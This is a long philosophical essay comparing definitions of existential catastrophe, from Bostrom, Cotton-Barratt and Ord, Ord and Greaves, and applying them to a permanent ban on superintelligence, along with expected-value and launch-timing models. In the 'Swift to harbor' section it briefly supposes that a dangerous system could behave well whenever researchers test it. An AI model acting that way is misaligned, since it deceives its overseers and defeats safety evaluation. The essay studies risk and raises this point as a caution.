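Bostrom also argued against trying to make humanity's present condition last. He thought it was transitional, like a rocket in midair. A rocket can remain on its launch pad for a long time, until wind and weather destroy it, and it can drift through space for even longer, but in midair it is burning fuel and cannot stay where it is. If the pilot reduces the thrust until the rocket barely hovers, it will hold its position a little longer and then crash. The pilot does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom therefore thought humanity should look for a safe path to technological maturity.

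The comparison works against permanent relinquishment only if humanity, too, is running out of something. It might be running out of time, because even a small yearly risk of extinction accumulates. If a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses has a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is less than one in 20,000. But a civilisation might also give up those weapons and bring its risk close to the natural level, under which people have already lived for hundreds of thousands of years. That would be more like landing the rocket than hovering, a possibility Bostrom didn't discuss. Even then, humanity would not last forever, because the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable.

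The rocket comparison is an even weaker argument for building superintelligence quickly, because more thrust doesn't help if the engine is about to explode. Bostrom wrote that the shortest path to the goal might not be the best one, and that a civilisation might be doomed if it gained certain technologies before it had enough insight and coordination. He also pointed out that engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn fuel, but nobody knows how to minimise existential risk. A pilot who hovers briefly to check the engine uses some fuel, just as the delay in the table carries a 5 percent risk.

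### Keeping options open

Bostrom's other argument is that people may be badly confused about what would make the future good, and may not yet be able to imagine the best possibilities. They should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He wanted future humanity to have better judgement, better global coordination and far more technology, without its values becoming corrupted.

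This is a good reason not to give up superintelligence permanently, because if later generations realize that something very valuable is beyond human reach without it, they will have no way to get it. It is an equally good reason not to build a superintelligence that nobody can correct, because its goals would determine the future before people had worked out what they wanted. A ban that people can repeal keeps both choices open while it lasts. A superintelligence that people could reliably control might too, since they could switch it off and return to a life without it.

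Both mistakes are irreversible, but extinction closes off every option. People who have permanently lost the ability to build a superintelligence can still change their governments, found new religions and argue about how to live. Someone who cares about keeping options open should therefore consider extinction worse than peaceful stagnation, although both score zero under maxipok. Stagnation under a regime that controls what people want would be much closer to extinction in this respect.

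An option is also of little use if nobody ever takes it. If every generation postpones the decision until an asteroid wipes humanity out, humanity will have gained nothing from the options it never used. Once further waiting brings little more safety or understanding, the argument favours making a decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should contain explicit reauthorisation clauses, which require governments to decide again whether to keep the treaty. Such a clause in a ban on superintelligence would make the ban less likely to become permanent through neglect, but it would also give impatient governments regular opportunities to end it too early.

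### Relinquishment as a way to reduce risk

Bostrom did not oppose all relinquishment in the 2013 paper, and he included relinquishing "dangerous directions of technological research" among the ways states might reduce existential risk. He thought every state might have to join, but he pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, which might make such cooperation easier.

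Bostrom illustrates the danger by comparing each new discovery to a ball that humanity draws from an urn without seeing its colour. A black ball would be an invention that is easy to make, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. If people keep drawing without effective ways to coordinate globally, monitor one another or restrict hazardous information, they may eventually draw one. Superintelligence could be a black ball if it turned out to be cheap to build and impossible to control.

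But in a note to the same passage, Bostrom warned that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone in the world, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, could create a serious risk of permanent stagnation or flawed realization under a repressive regime, at least without adequate safeguards. In the example of the delay, stricter enforcement could lower the 5 percent risk during the waiting years but raise the chance that the delay becomes permanent.

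## How later definitions classify the same choice

Under Bostrom's 2013 criteria, we can classify a permanent refusal to build superintelligence without judging how good life is afterwards. Most later definitions require that judgement, and some also require an estimate of what would have happened without the refusal.

Suppose the people of the world debate superintelligence for a generation and freely agree never to build it, whether from computers or improved brains. They stop the research that leads to it. Each new generation could repeal the agreement and finish the research in about a century, but none wants to. People flourish on Earth until a natural disaster kills them all. This is a crunch by Bostrom's 2002 definition, assuming people never become posthuman, and permanent stagnation by his 2013 definition, assuming nobody can reach technological maturity without superintelligence.

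H.F. described a similar future in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which humans remain the dominant species for more than about 10,000 years and either never develop artificial general intelligence or ban it. H.F. later added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic. That matters for policy, but the scenario is still useful for testing definitions of existential catastrophe, even if it is unlikely.

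### Expected value instead of potential

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case that Bostrom's wording doesn't settle. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should avoid for the same reasons as existential catastrophes. If it is one, we would have to withdraw the label if humanity escaped, because the loss of potential would turn out not to have been permanent.

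They concluded that potential is not all or nothing, and instead defined an existential catastrophe as something that destroys much of the future's expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The probabilities are meant to be objective, and "value" means whatever we care about. On this definition, the regime's takeover is a catastrophe even if people later escape. If the chance of escape disappears instead, that is another catastrophe, because it removes most of the remaining expected value.

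To apply this to the agreement, let the best feasible future be worth 100 and extinction 0. If the expected value before the agreement is *E* and the future without superintelligence is worth *v*, the agreement loses a fraction 1 − *v*/*E* of the expected value. Suppose everyone had expected humanity to build a superintelligence, which would lead either to the best future or to extinction. *E* then equals the percentage chance of the best future.

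| Value of the future without superintelligence | 90% chance that building succeeds | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses 99% | loses 98% | loses 90% |
| 20 | loses 78% | loses 60% | doubles |
| 60 | loses 33% | gains 20% | grows sixfold |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord didn't say how large a "large fraction" is. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested 90 percent but thought 50 percent would also be reasonable. With a threshold of 50 percent, the agreement is a catastrophe in five of the nine cases. In the two cases at the bottom right, where expected value doubles or grows sixfold, the agreement is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than before. By Bostrom's 2013 criteria, all nine cases are permanent stagnation.

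People will disagree about which row is right. On the total view, the future without superintelligence may be worth far less than 1. Someone who thinks a long and happy life for everyone on Earth is most of what matters might value it at more than 60.

The classification also depends on whether people expected the agreement. Suppose that building superintelligence is worth 80, a future without it is worth 20, and the chance of an agreement was 90 percent before it was signed. The expected value was then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80, or 26. Signing reduces it to 20, a loss of 23 percent, which is hardly a large fraction. Most of the expected value was lost earlier, as the agreement became likely. If expected value fell from 80 to 20 at a constant percentage rate over fifty years, each year's loss would be less than 3 percent, and no single year would count as a catastrophe. Treating the fifty years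 as one event avoids this result, but it makes the classification depend on how we divide up history.

Whether signing the agreement is a catastrophe can depend on how likely later generations are to repeal it. Suppose the expected value is 70 before the agreement, 5 for a future without superintelligence, and 80 for a future in which a later generation repeals the agreement and builds superintelligence more safely. With an even chance of repeal, signing lowers expected value to 42.5, a loss of 39 percent. With a 10 percent chance, signing lowers it to 12.5, a loss of 82 percent. If later generations had an even chance of repealing the agreement and then lost the ability to do so, expected value would fall from 42.5 to 5. The catastrophe would then be the loss of that ability, perhaps centuries after the signing.

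Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought the word "catastrophe" applies more naturally to events than to things that never happen. They gave the example of a planet where life might have arisen but didn't. It is clearer to say that this planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Similarly, a humanity that never gets round to building a superintelligence has missed something, perhaps something enormous, but not through a particular event, such as signing an agreement never to build one. The 2013 criteria treat both cases alike, since humanity never reaches technological maturity in either.

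### Dystopias that people want

Toby Ord returned to the term "potential" in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to the quotations in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, by potential he meant all the futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on inventions nobody has made yet.

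According to Ord, humanity can lose its potential through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which *The Precipice* describes as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The people in the fixed scenario have not died out, their civilisation is intact, and there is nothing terrible about how they live. Yet if their choice ever became irreversible, it would close off most of the futures that were once open, possibly including the best ones. The general definition may therefore cover this case, although none of the three descriptions fits it well.

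Their consent would not by itself exclude them. Ord divided dystopias into undesired ones, which nobody wants, enforced ones, which only some people want, and desired ones, which most or all of the people living in them want. *Venn diagrams* quotes his examples of the desired kind:

- worlds that never recognise some important harm or injustice and so go on committing it
- worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion
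- worlds in which people replace themselves with something much less valuable without realising it, such as machines that cannot feel

People in the first and last of these worlds are making a mistake about value, and the religious world presumably also rests on one. In the last world they go wrong by building something, so a free decision to go ahead with superintelligence could also produce a desired dystopia. Whether the agreement belongs on the list seems to depend on whether its makers misjudged what they were giving up. They made no such mistake if they knew that nobody could control a superintelligence, but their case is closer to Ord's examples if they could have had a safe one and never understood what it offered.

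The phrase "little or no value" is also ambiguous because it lacks a standard of comparison. In an encyclopedia entry on the forum, Pablo (2023) imagined a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Under classical utilitarianism, that world may count as a dystopia if it is permanent, because people would never realise most of the attainable value. It contains a great deal of value compared with any society in history, but almost none compared with a galaxy full of happy people. A reader who finds it absurd to call this world a dystopia has a reason to doubt either the label or the utilitarian comparison.

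*Venn diagrams* points out that a desired dystopia might involve no sudden rise in deaths and no economic damage, and that the people living in it might never recognise it as a catastrophe. This fits the fixed scenario, if that scenario is a dystopia at all. But it also means that neither these people's happiness nor their opinion of their choice can settle whether it is one. Anyone who calls it a dystopia still has to argue that its inhabitants are missing something important.

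Ord's definition may also not fit because, as long as each generation can repeal the agreement, the futures with superintelligence remain open. Humanity has then kept its potential but isn't using it. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* raises this possibility: "What if humanity maintains its potential, but doesn't use it well?" In Ord's clearer cases, by contrast, people could not recover even if they wanted to. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked him how humanity could lose its potential without dying out, his first example was a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment.

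On a literal reading of Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe is the natural disaster that eventually kills humanity. The agreement is not a catastrophe when people sign it, or ten thousand years later if people can still repeal it. It would make the disaster more likely only if superintelligence would have helped to prevent it. Under the 2013 criteria, by contrast, a history that ends before anyone finishes the research counts as stagnation.

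### How long an abstaining humanity might last

How much the people in the scenario lose depends partly on how long they have before the disaster. In a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, Ord argued that because humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, the risk of natural extinction should be lower than about 1 in 1,000 per century.

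At a risk of 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 14 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 about 82 percent. The record of survival is therefore strong evidence against the highest figure but only weak evidence against the middle one. This evidence is weaker than it looks if Bostrom was right that survivors always look back on a record of survival.

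If the risk stays constant at *h* per century, humanity lasts 1/*h* centuries on average. That is 100,000 years at 1 in 1,000, and a million years at 1 in 10,000, so a million peaceful years is a reasonable expectation only near the lower rate. People could lower the risk without superintelligence, for instance by learning to deflect asteroids. But Ord wrote on the opening page of *The Precipice* that Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a million years is short by comparison.

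These calculations leave out the dangers that people create. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming hundred years is 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI. If the causes are independent and the agreement removes all of the AI risk, the chance of avoiding one over that period rises from 5/6 to (5/6) ÷ (9/10), or about 92.6 percent. That leaves a risk of 7.4 percent, nearly all of it man-made. If that risk stayed the same in every later century, an existential catastrophe would occur after about 1,350 years on average.

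| Risk per century | Average time before catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 7.4 percent (Ord's estimates without AI) | about 1,350 years |
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit from the natural record) | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 years |

The top row only approximates a lifespan, because Ord's estimates include collapses and dystopias that leave survivors. There is also no reason for the risk to stay constant. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the book came out. But the gap between the rows is too wide for these details to change the conclusion. To expect to last a million years, people would have to cut the remaining risk to less than a seven-hundredth of its present level. Giving up superintelligence would only begin that work, and some of it might be harder without a superintelligence to help.

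The speed of the work matters too. If the risk stayed at 7.4 percent per century for five centuries and then fell to 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have a 68 percent chance of surviving those five centuries and could then expect to last another million years.

The same figures are relevant to what writers about the long-term future call a "long reflection", a period in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. People could refrain from building superintelligence throughout. For the first few thousand years, nobody could tell this humanity from the one in the fixed scenario, since both would be living well on Earth without superintelligence. But the long reflection ends in a decision, whereas humanity in the fixed scenario never makes one or repeatedly decides to leave things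 as they are.

Almost all of the loss in the fixed scenario comes from never going ahead, because waiting loses little on the scale that interested Ord. Galaxies are moving out of humanity's reach as space expands, but he wrote in *The Precipice* that the relative loss each year is only about one part in five billion. Humanity would therefore lose about two millionths of what it could reach if it reflected for 10,000 years, and about a five-thousandth if it reflected for a million.

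The greater drawback of a long reflection is that humanity might die out before it ends. At a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. At 7.4 percent per century, its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for that long is less than one in 2,000. So a long reflection makes sense only once humanity has dealt with most of its other dangers. If people reflected carefully and concluded that the best future contains no superintelligence, it would be odd to say their choice destroyed humanity's potential, at least if they were right.

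### What "potential" could mean

Greaves examined both kinds of definition and found that neither "potential" nor "expected value" has a single obvious meaning. She considered three ways to understand potential.

One reading of "potential" is the value of the best future that remains possible. On this reading, the agreement destroys no potential, because it could be repealed. But hardly anything else would destroy potential either, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. Greaves gives a less fanciful example, a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as before, though people will almost certainly never see it, and she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe.

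Another reading defines humanity's potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action from now on. This reading is the most favourable to a free agreement. If the best course is to repeal the agreement in two hundred years, when superintelligence has become safe, then humanity's potential includes everything that would follow, even if nobody will ever vote for repeal. Greaves rejects this reading because it excludes catastrophes that consist in people behaving badly, such as a dictatorship that could end if the right people acted well. Her objection is persuasive for dictatorships, but some readers may welcome the result for the agreement, because it distinguishes choosing not to build superintelligence from being unable to.

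Greaves favours understanding potential as expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent in theory. On this view, a free people's settled unwillingness to build a superintelligence lowers humanity's potential just as a practical obstacle would. If there is a 1 percent chance that anyone ever repeals the agreement, the expected value is the same whether secret police or contentment keeps it in place, except that contented people have more valuable lives in the meantime.

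### What "expected value" could mean

Expected value depends on whose probabilities one uses. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those that a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person has worked them out. She also has to explain what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss of expected value, since most events are both causes and evidence.

Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, while the public still hopes for a successful revolt. When people discover the truth, their expectations collapse, but the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that had already happened. To get this result, Greaves distinguishes conditioning, which adjusts every belief on which the event bears as evidence, from counterfactual imaging, which supposes that the event happened and adjusts only what it would cause.

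The choice between the two can reverse the verdict on the agreement. In an example with invented numbers, people think it equally likely that superintelligence can be controlled and that it can't. Building one is worth 90 if it can be controlled and 10 if it can't. The agreement leads to a future worth 20 if it lasts, but there is an even chance that a later generation repeals it and builds one. The agreement is worth (20 + 90)/2, or 55, if control is possible, and (20 + 10)/2, or 15, if it isn't. People have a 10 percent chance of signing if control is possible and a 90 percent chance if it isn't, because in that case researchers will probably discover that control is impossible. If people don't sign, they build one.

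Before anyone knows what will happen, the expected value is 50.5:

- With conditioning, news of the agreement raises the probability that control is impossible to 90 percent. Expected value falls to 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 55, or 19, a loss of 62 percent.
- With imaging, the probability stays at 50 percent, because signing a treaty doesn't make machines harder to control. Expected value falls to 35, a loss of 31 percent.

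With a threshold of 50 percent, the agreement is a catastrophe only under conditioning. Half of that apparent loss reflects bad news about superintelligence that the agreement did not cause. This seems a good reason to follow Greaves and use imaging, especially since a well-informed humanity would probably sign only if it had such news.

Greaves also considers using objective chances of the kind found in ordinary descriptions of the world, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads. If these chances reflect whether superintelligence can be controlled, using them may classify the choice differently from using the evidence. People might sign the agreement because they have overwhelming evidence that superintelligence would kill them, and so give up a future that was in fact nearly certain to go well. Signing would then be a catastrophe judged by the objective chances, even though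 it avoided one judged by the evidence. Greaves leans towards using the evidence because it is unclear which level of description, from chemistry to social science, should supply the chances.

Evidential probabilities also give an awkward result for a historian living three thousand years after the agreement. The historian already knows that people signed it, so supposing that they did doesn't change the historian's expectations, and the agreement doesn't count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that the historian could still say that it *was* a catastrophe relative to what people knew beforehand.

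A definition could also ignore expectations and consider only what actually happens. The agreement would then be a catastrophe if humanity would have had a far better future without it, but it would have saved humanity if the machine would have killed everyone, however safe the project looked. Greaves considers this a reasonable definition, but nobody could apply it with certainty at the time. It may also have strange results, since helping a stranger across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to lead to a permanent dictatorship.

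Greaves prefers the definition "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She measures the fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. This approach works only if early extinction would be an enormous loss, which she notes some person-affecting views may deny. She added permanence to exclude a brief episode of astronomical suffering after which life returns to normal.

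The word "permanent" can be read in two ways when applied to the agreement. If it means that people's prospects, as judged at the time of signing, are worse for every later period, an agreement with a small chance of repeal can qualify. If it means that the loss never in fact ends, people can't know whether the agreement qualifies until the end of history, which is the same difficulty that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to abandon the concept of potential. The first reading fits better with Greaves's treatment of the dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling.

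### The verdicts side by side

The newer definitions have not replaced Bostrom's. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could end humanity and how likely it is, still uses his 2013 wording. A definition that covers only premature extinction is also available, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended using the term "extinction risk" for that meaning.

| Definition | Verdict on the agreement | Assumption that drives the verdict | Does reversibility change it? |
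|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction only | Not a catastrophe, though the disaster that later kills everyone may be | Survival is all that counts | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Catastrophe, if people never become posthuman | Humanity's potential is to become posthuman | Only if people do become posthuman later |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Catastrophe | Nobody can reach technological maturity without superintelligence | Yes, if people later reach maturity or could do so easily and quickly |
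| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, loss of expected value | Catastrophe, neither, or eucatastrophe | How good the remaining future is, compared with what was likely before | Yes, in proportion to the chance of repeal |
| Ord in *The Precipice*, loss of potential | Probably not a catastrophe while repeal is possible | Potential means the futures still open, whether or not people choose them | Yes; once the choice is irreversible, the verdict depends on whether the future is bad enough |
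| Greaves, potential as the best possible future | Not a catastrophe | Even the remotest possibility counts | Hardly, because almost nothing is strictly irreversible |
| Greaves, potential if humanity acts as well as possible | Not a catastrophe while a wise generation could repeal it | Unwillingness to build doesn't reduce potential | Yes, but only the ability to repeal matters, not the likelihood |
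| Greaves, loss of actual value | Catastrophe only if humanity would in fact have done far better | What would have happened without the agreement | Yes, if people actually reverse it in time |
| Greaves, preferred definition | Catastrophe if the evidence beforehand implies a large, permanent loss | The evidence about superintelligence, and the value of the remaining future | Yes, through the chance of repeal and the condition of permanence |

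## How much would be lost, and by whom

Most of the later definitions require an estimate of how much humanity would lose by never building superintelligence. Bostrom has made two such estimates, using opposite assumptions about whose lives count. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live, and by that measure a thousand-year ban on superintelligence would do almost no harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now, which makes a thousand-year ban as bad as a permanent one.

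### Everyone who could ever live

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, and uses the energy of its stars to run human minds on computers. His estimate multiplies a few rough figures:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
3. A human mind needs about 10^17 operations per second, so each star could support 10^25 minds.
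4. All the stars together could support 10^38 minds at a time.

If a life lasts about a century, humanity loses the chance of 10^38 lives for every century of delay, or about 10^29 lives per second. For readers who doubt that minds could run on computers, Bostrom repeated the estimate with ten billion ordinary people around each star, and the loss was still more than ten trillion lives per second.

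Despite these losses, Bostrom put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, while an existential catastrophe also loses all later lives. If the stars could support a constant population for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of those lives, the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

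At this rate, a hundred-year ban on superintelligence loses one ten-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. This reasoning can't justify a permanent ban, because a permanent ban gives up the future that the added safety was supposed to protect.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that there could be 10^16 more human lives of normal length if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If humanity spreads as far through the universe as it can, and most minds run on computers, there could be at least 10^52. A humanity that stayed on Earth without superintelligence might reach the full 10^16, but that is only one part in 10^36 of the larger figure. Someone who accepted both figures and the total view would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of the larger future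 to the certainty of the smaller one.

Not all of this loss comes from giving up superintelligence. People might manage to settle other stars without it, and Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. That is roughly 10^32 lives, far more than if humanity stayed on Earth, but still smaller than 10^52 by a factor of about 10^20. A ban on every kind of superintelligence would probably rule out the larger figure, since anyone who could run that many human minds on computers could also speed them up or improve them.

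The argument doesn't depend on strict utilitarianism either. Bostrom pointed out that someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty will also find the loss enormous, if a substantial part of that value keeps growing with the number of good lives and doesn't depend much on when they occur. The argument fails for people who think total value levels off as the number of good lives grows. Someone who thinks ten trillion good lives are nearly as valuable as 10^52 would see little reason to risk the first ten trillion for the rest.

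### Only the people alive now

Bostrom's other way of counting dates from 2002, when he remarked that if a good future has to include many of the people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster. He would have classed it as a shriek rather than a crunch, because posthumans would exist but too few of them would be people now alive. He added in a note that on this view the disaster may already be happening.

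A year later Bostrom asked what a utilitarian should do who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to benefit from the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about forty years from each of six billion people. He considered this a large disaster, but only roughly as large as poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it unjustified to say that the chance of the necessary breakthroughs happening in our lifetimes is below 1 percent. People now alive might therefore gain an enormous amount if they survive until then. So a utilitarian of this kind must weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first, and has more reason than a total utilitarian to hurry.

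The simplest model of this trade-off in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which he gets by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a world life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

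If launching kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answered that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette.

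The 97 percent figure depends heavily on how long people would live and how much they value distant years. The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to the same choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years of life, all valued equally | 97 percent |
| Only 60 more years instead of 40 | 33 percent |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing returns | 93 percent |
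| 1,400 years, discounted at 3 percent a year | 44 percent |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3 percent, and life is twice as good | 72 percent |

Because of diminishing returns, an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom assumes a moderate degree of this caution, based on health economics studies, and it barely changes the result.

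Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is, even if you are sure of living to see it. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the break-even risk falls by more than half. Someone who discounts the future this much and thinks that a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone should prefer never building to building now. They might still prefer to build later, if the risk falls.

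### How long to wait

In a fuller model, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting one more year makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year who would otherwise have lived for centuries. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

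(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower, people should launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. His formula then gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 3.9 years |
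| 95 percent | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10 percent fall reduces a 50 percent risk to 45 percent. People don't need to wait long if research is very fast, and they gain little by waiting if it is very slow. Only someone who starts out almost certain of disaster should wait for decades, and in the model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

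Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns affect the best delay less than they affect the comparison with never building superintelligence. If the launch carries a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about nine years, or eleven if people discount the future at 3 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay drops to less than seven years. But even if life afterwards were a million times better, people should wait about three and a half years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Diminishing returns make people more cautious and lengthen the delay again.

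Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay before launching superintelligence. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. Bostrom rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view gives the young the strongest claim, and makes the best delay much longer because a launch puts their normal lifespan at risk. Bostrom replies that old age is unattractive today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

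Bostrom's model simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which overstates the harm of short delays. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the population. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but using 1 percent in his formula instead of 2.5 lengthens the nine-year delay to about seventeen years. His conclusion that people shouldn't wait for centuries still holds after this correction, but a preference for delays of under ten years may not.

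### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

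On these assumptions, a pause after the system exists improves safety more per year than a pause before it. The best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many cases people should also speed up the earlier work, so that this faster safety progress starts sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would also learn from tests during the pause, so they should launch the system sooner if the results are good and keep working if they are bad.

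The advice depends on whether anyone can pause in the harbour. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a competitor would soon catch up with a developer that paused alone. A longer pause requires an agreement, and racing to the harbour may make rivals less willing to sign one. The advice also assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen. If a dangerous system can behave well whenever researchers test it, studying it may reassure them without making anyone safer.

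A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he is more concerned about an international body with wide discretion over timing. He considers a tightly enforced global ban more likely to become permanent than a pause by one developer, because the ban would leave no place where the work could continue.

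Contrary to one reader's suspicion, the paper's model doesn't lead to endless delay as long as research stays on schedule. If the best delay is three years today, it will be two years a year from now, because the risk will have fallen. If research stalled, people would have to recalculate with slower progress, which often favours launching sooner because there is less to wait for.

Someone who cares about the survival of humanity as a whole should wait longer than Bostrom's model suggests. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose again that the risk of building is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk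 of building is just below 1 percent. On Bostrom's person-affecting model, they should launch after nine years, when the risk is still 19 percent.

Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the example, a 0.5 percent annual risk from other dangers would justify launching at a risk of 4 to 5 percent. He also warned that it is rational for selfish actors to accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a developer who follows Bostrom's formula may use a new technique to launch nine years earlier at almost the same risk.

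### Which view makes permanence a disaster

The two ways of counting disagree most about delay and permanence. In this table, the total view assumes a future of a billion years.

| What happens | Loss on the total view | Loss for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes eighty years late | About one part in 12 million | Nearly everything it could have given them |
| It comes ten million years late | 1 percent | Everything it could have given them |
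| It never comes | Almost everything | Everything it could have given them |
| Humanity goes extinct today | Almost everything | The same, plus the 40 years or so that each had left |

Once a delay outlasts everyone now alive, they lose nothing more if it is extended, so Max More's argument about people who die while they wait is no stronger against a permanent ban than against one that lasts a lifetime. Someone who calls permanence catastrophic because of the 10^52 potential future lives can't also call a cautious eighty-year delay a catastrophe on the same grounds.

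On a person-affecting view, counting people not yet born doesn't change the loss much. Bostrom pointed out in a note to *Astronomical Waste* that almost any action with large effects changes who will exist. A ban on superintelligence would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the population would be made up of different people than if there had been no ban. Those born under the ban couldn't say it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Bostrom concluded that, on this view, effects on who comes into existence give no general moral reason to act.

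On this view, nobody wrongs the 10^52 people by never creating them. But people born under the ban still have an interest in how long they live. Those alive in 2200 could complain that their contemporaries refuse to lift it, but not that anyone introduced it. Permanent relinquishment therefore imposes a loss on each generation in turn, which that generation could stop by lifting the ban. The losses may be large, but humanity never loses its whole future at a single moment.

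The same reasoning makes extinction a smaller disaster, since nobody wrongs the unborn by ending the human race either. Many people find this hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that only existing people matter. But someone can think extinction is terrible for reasons other than the number of people who would never live.

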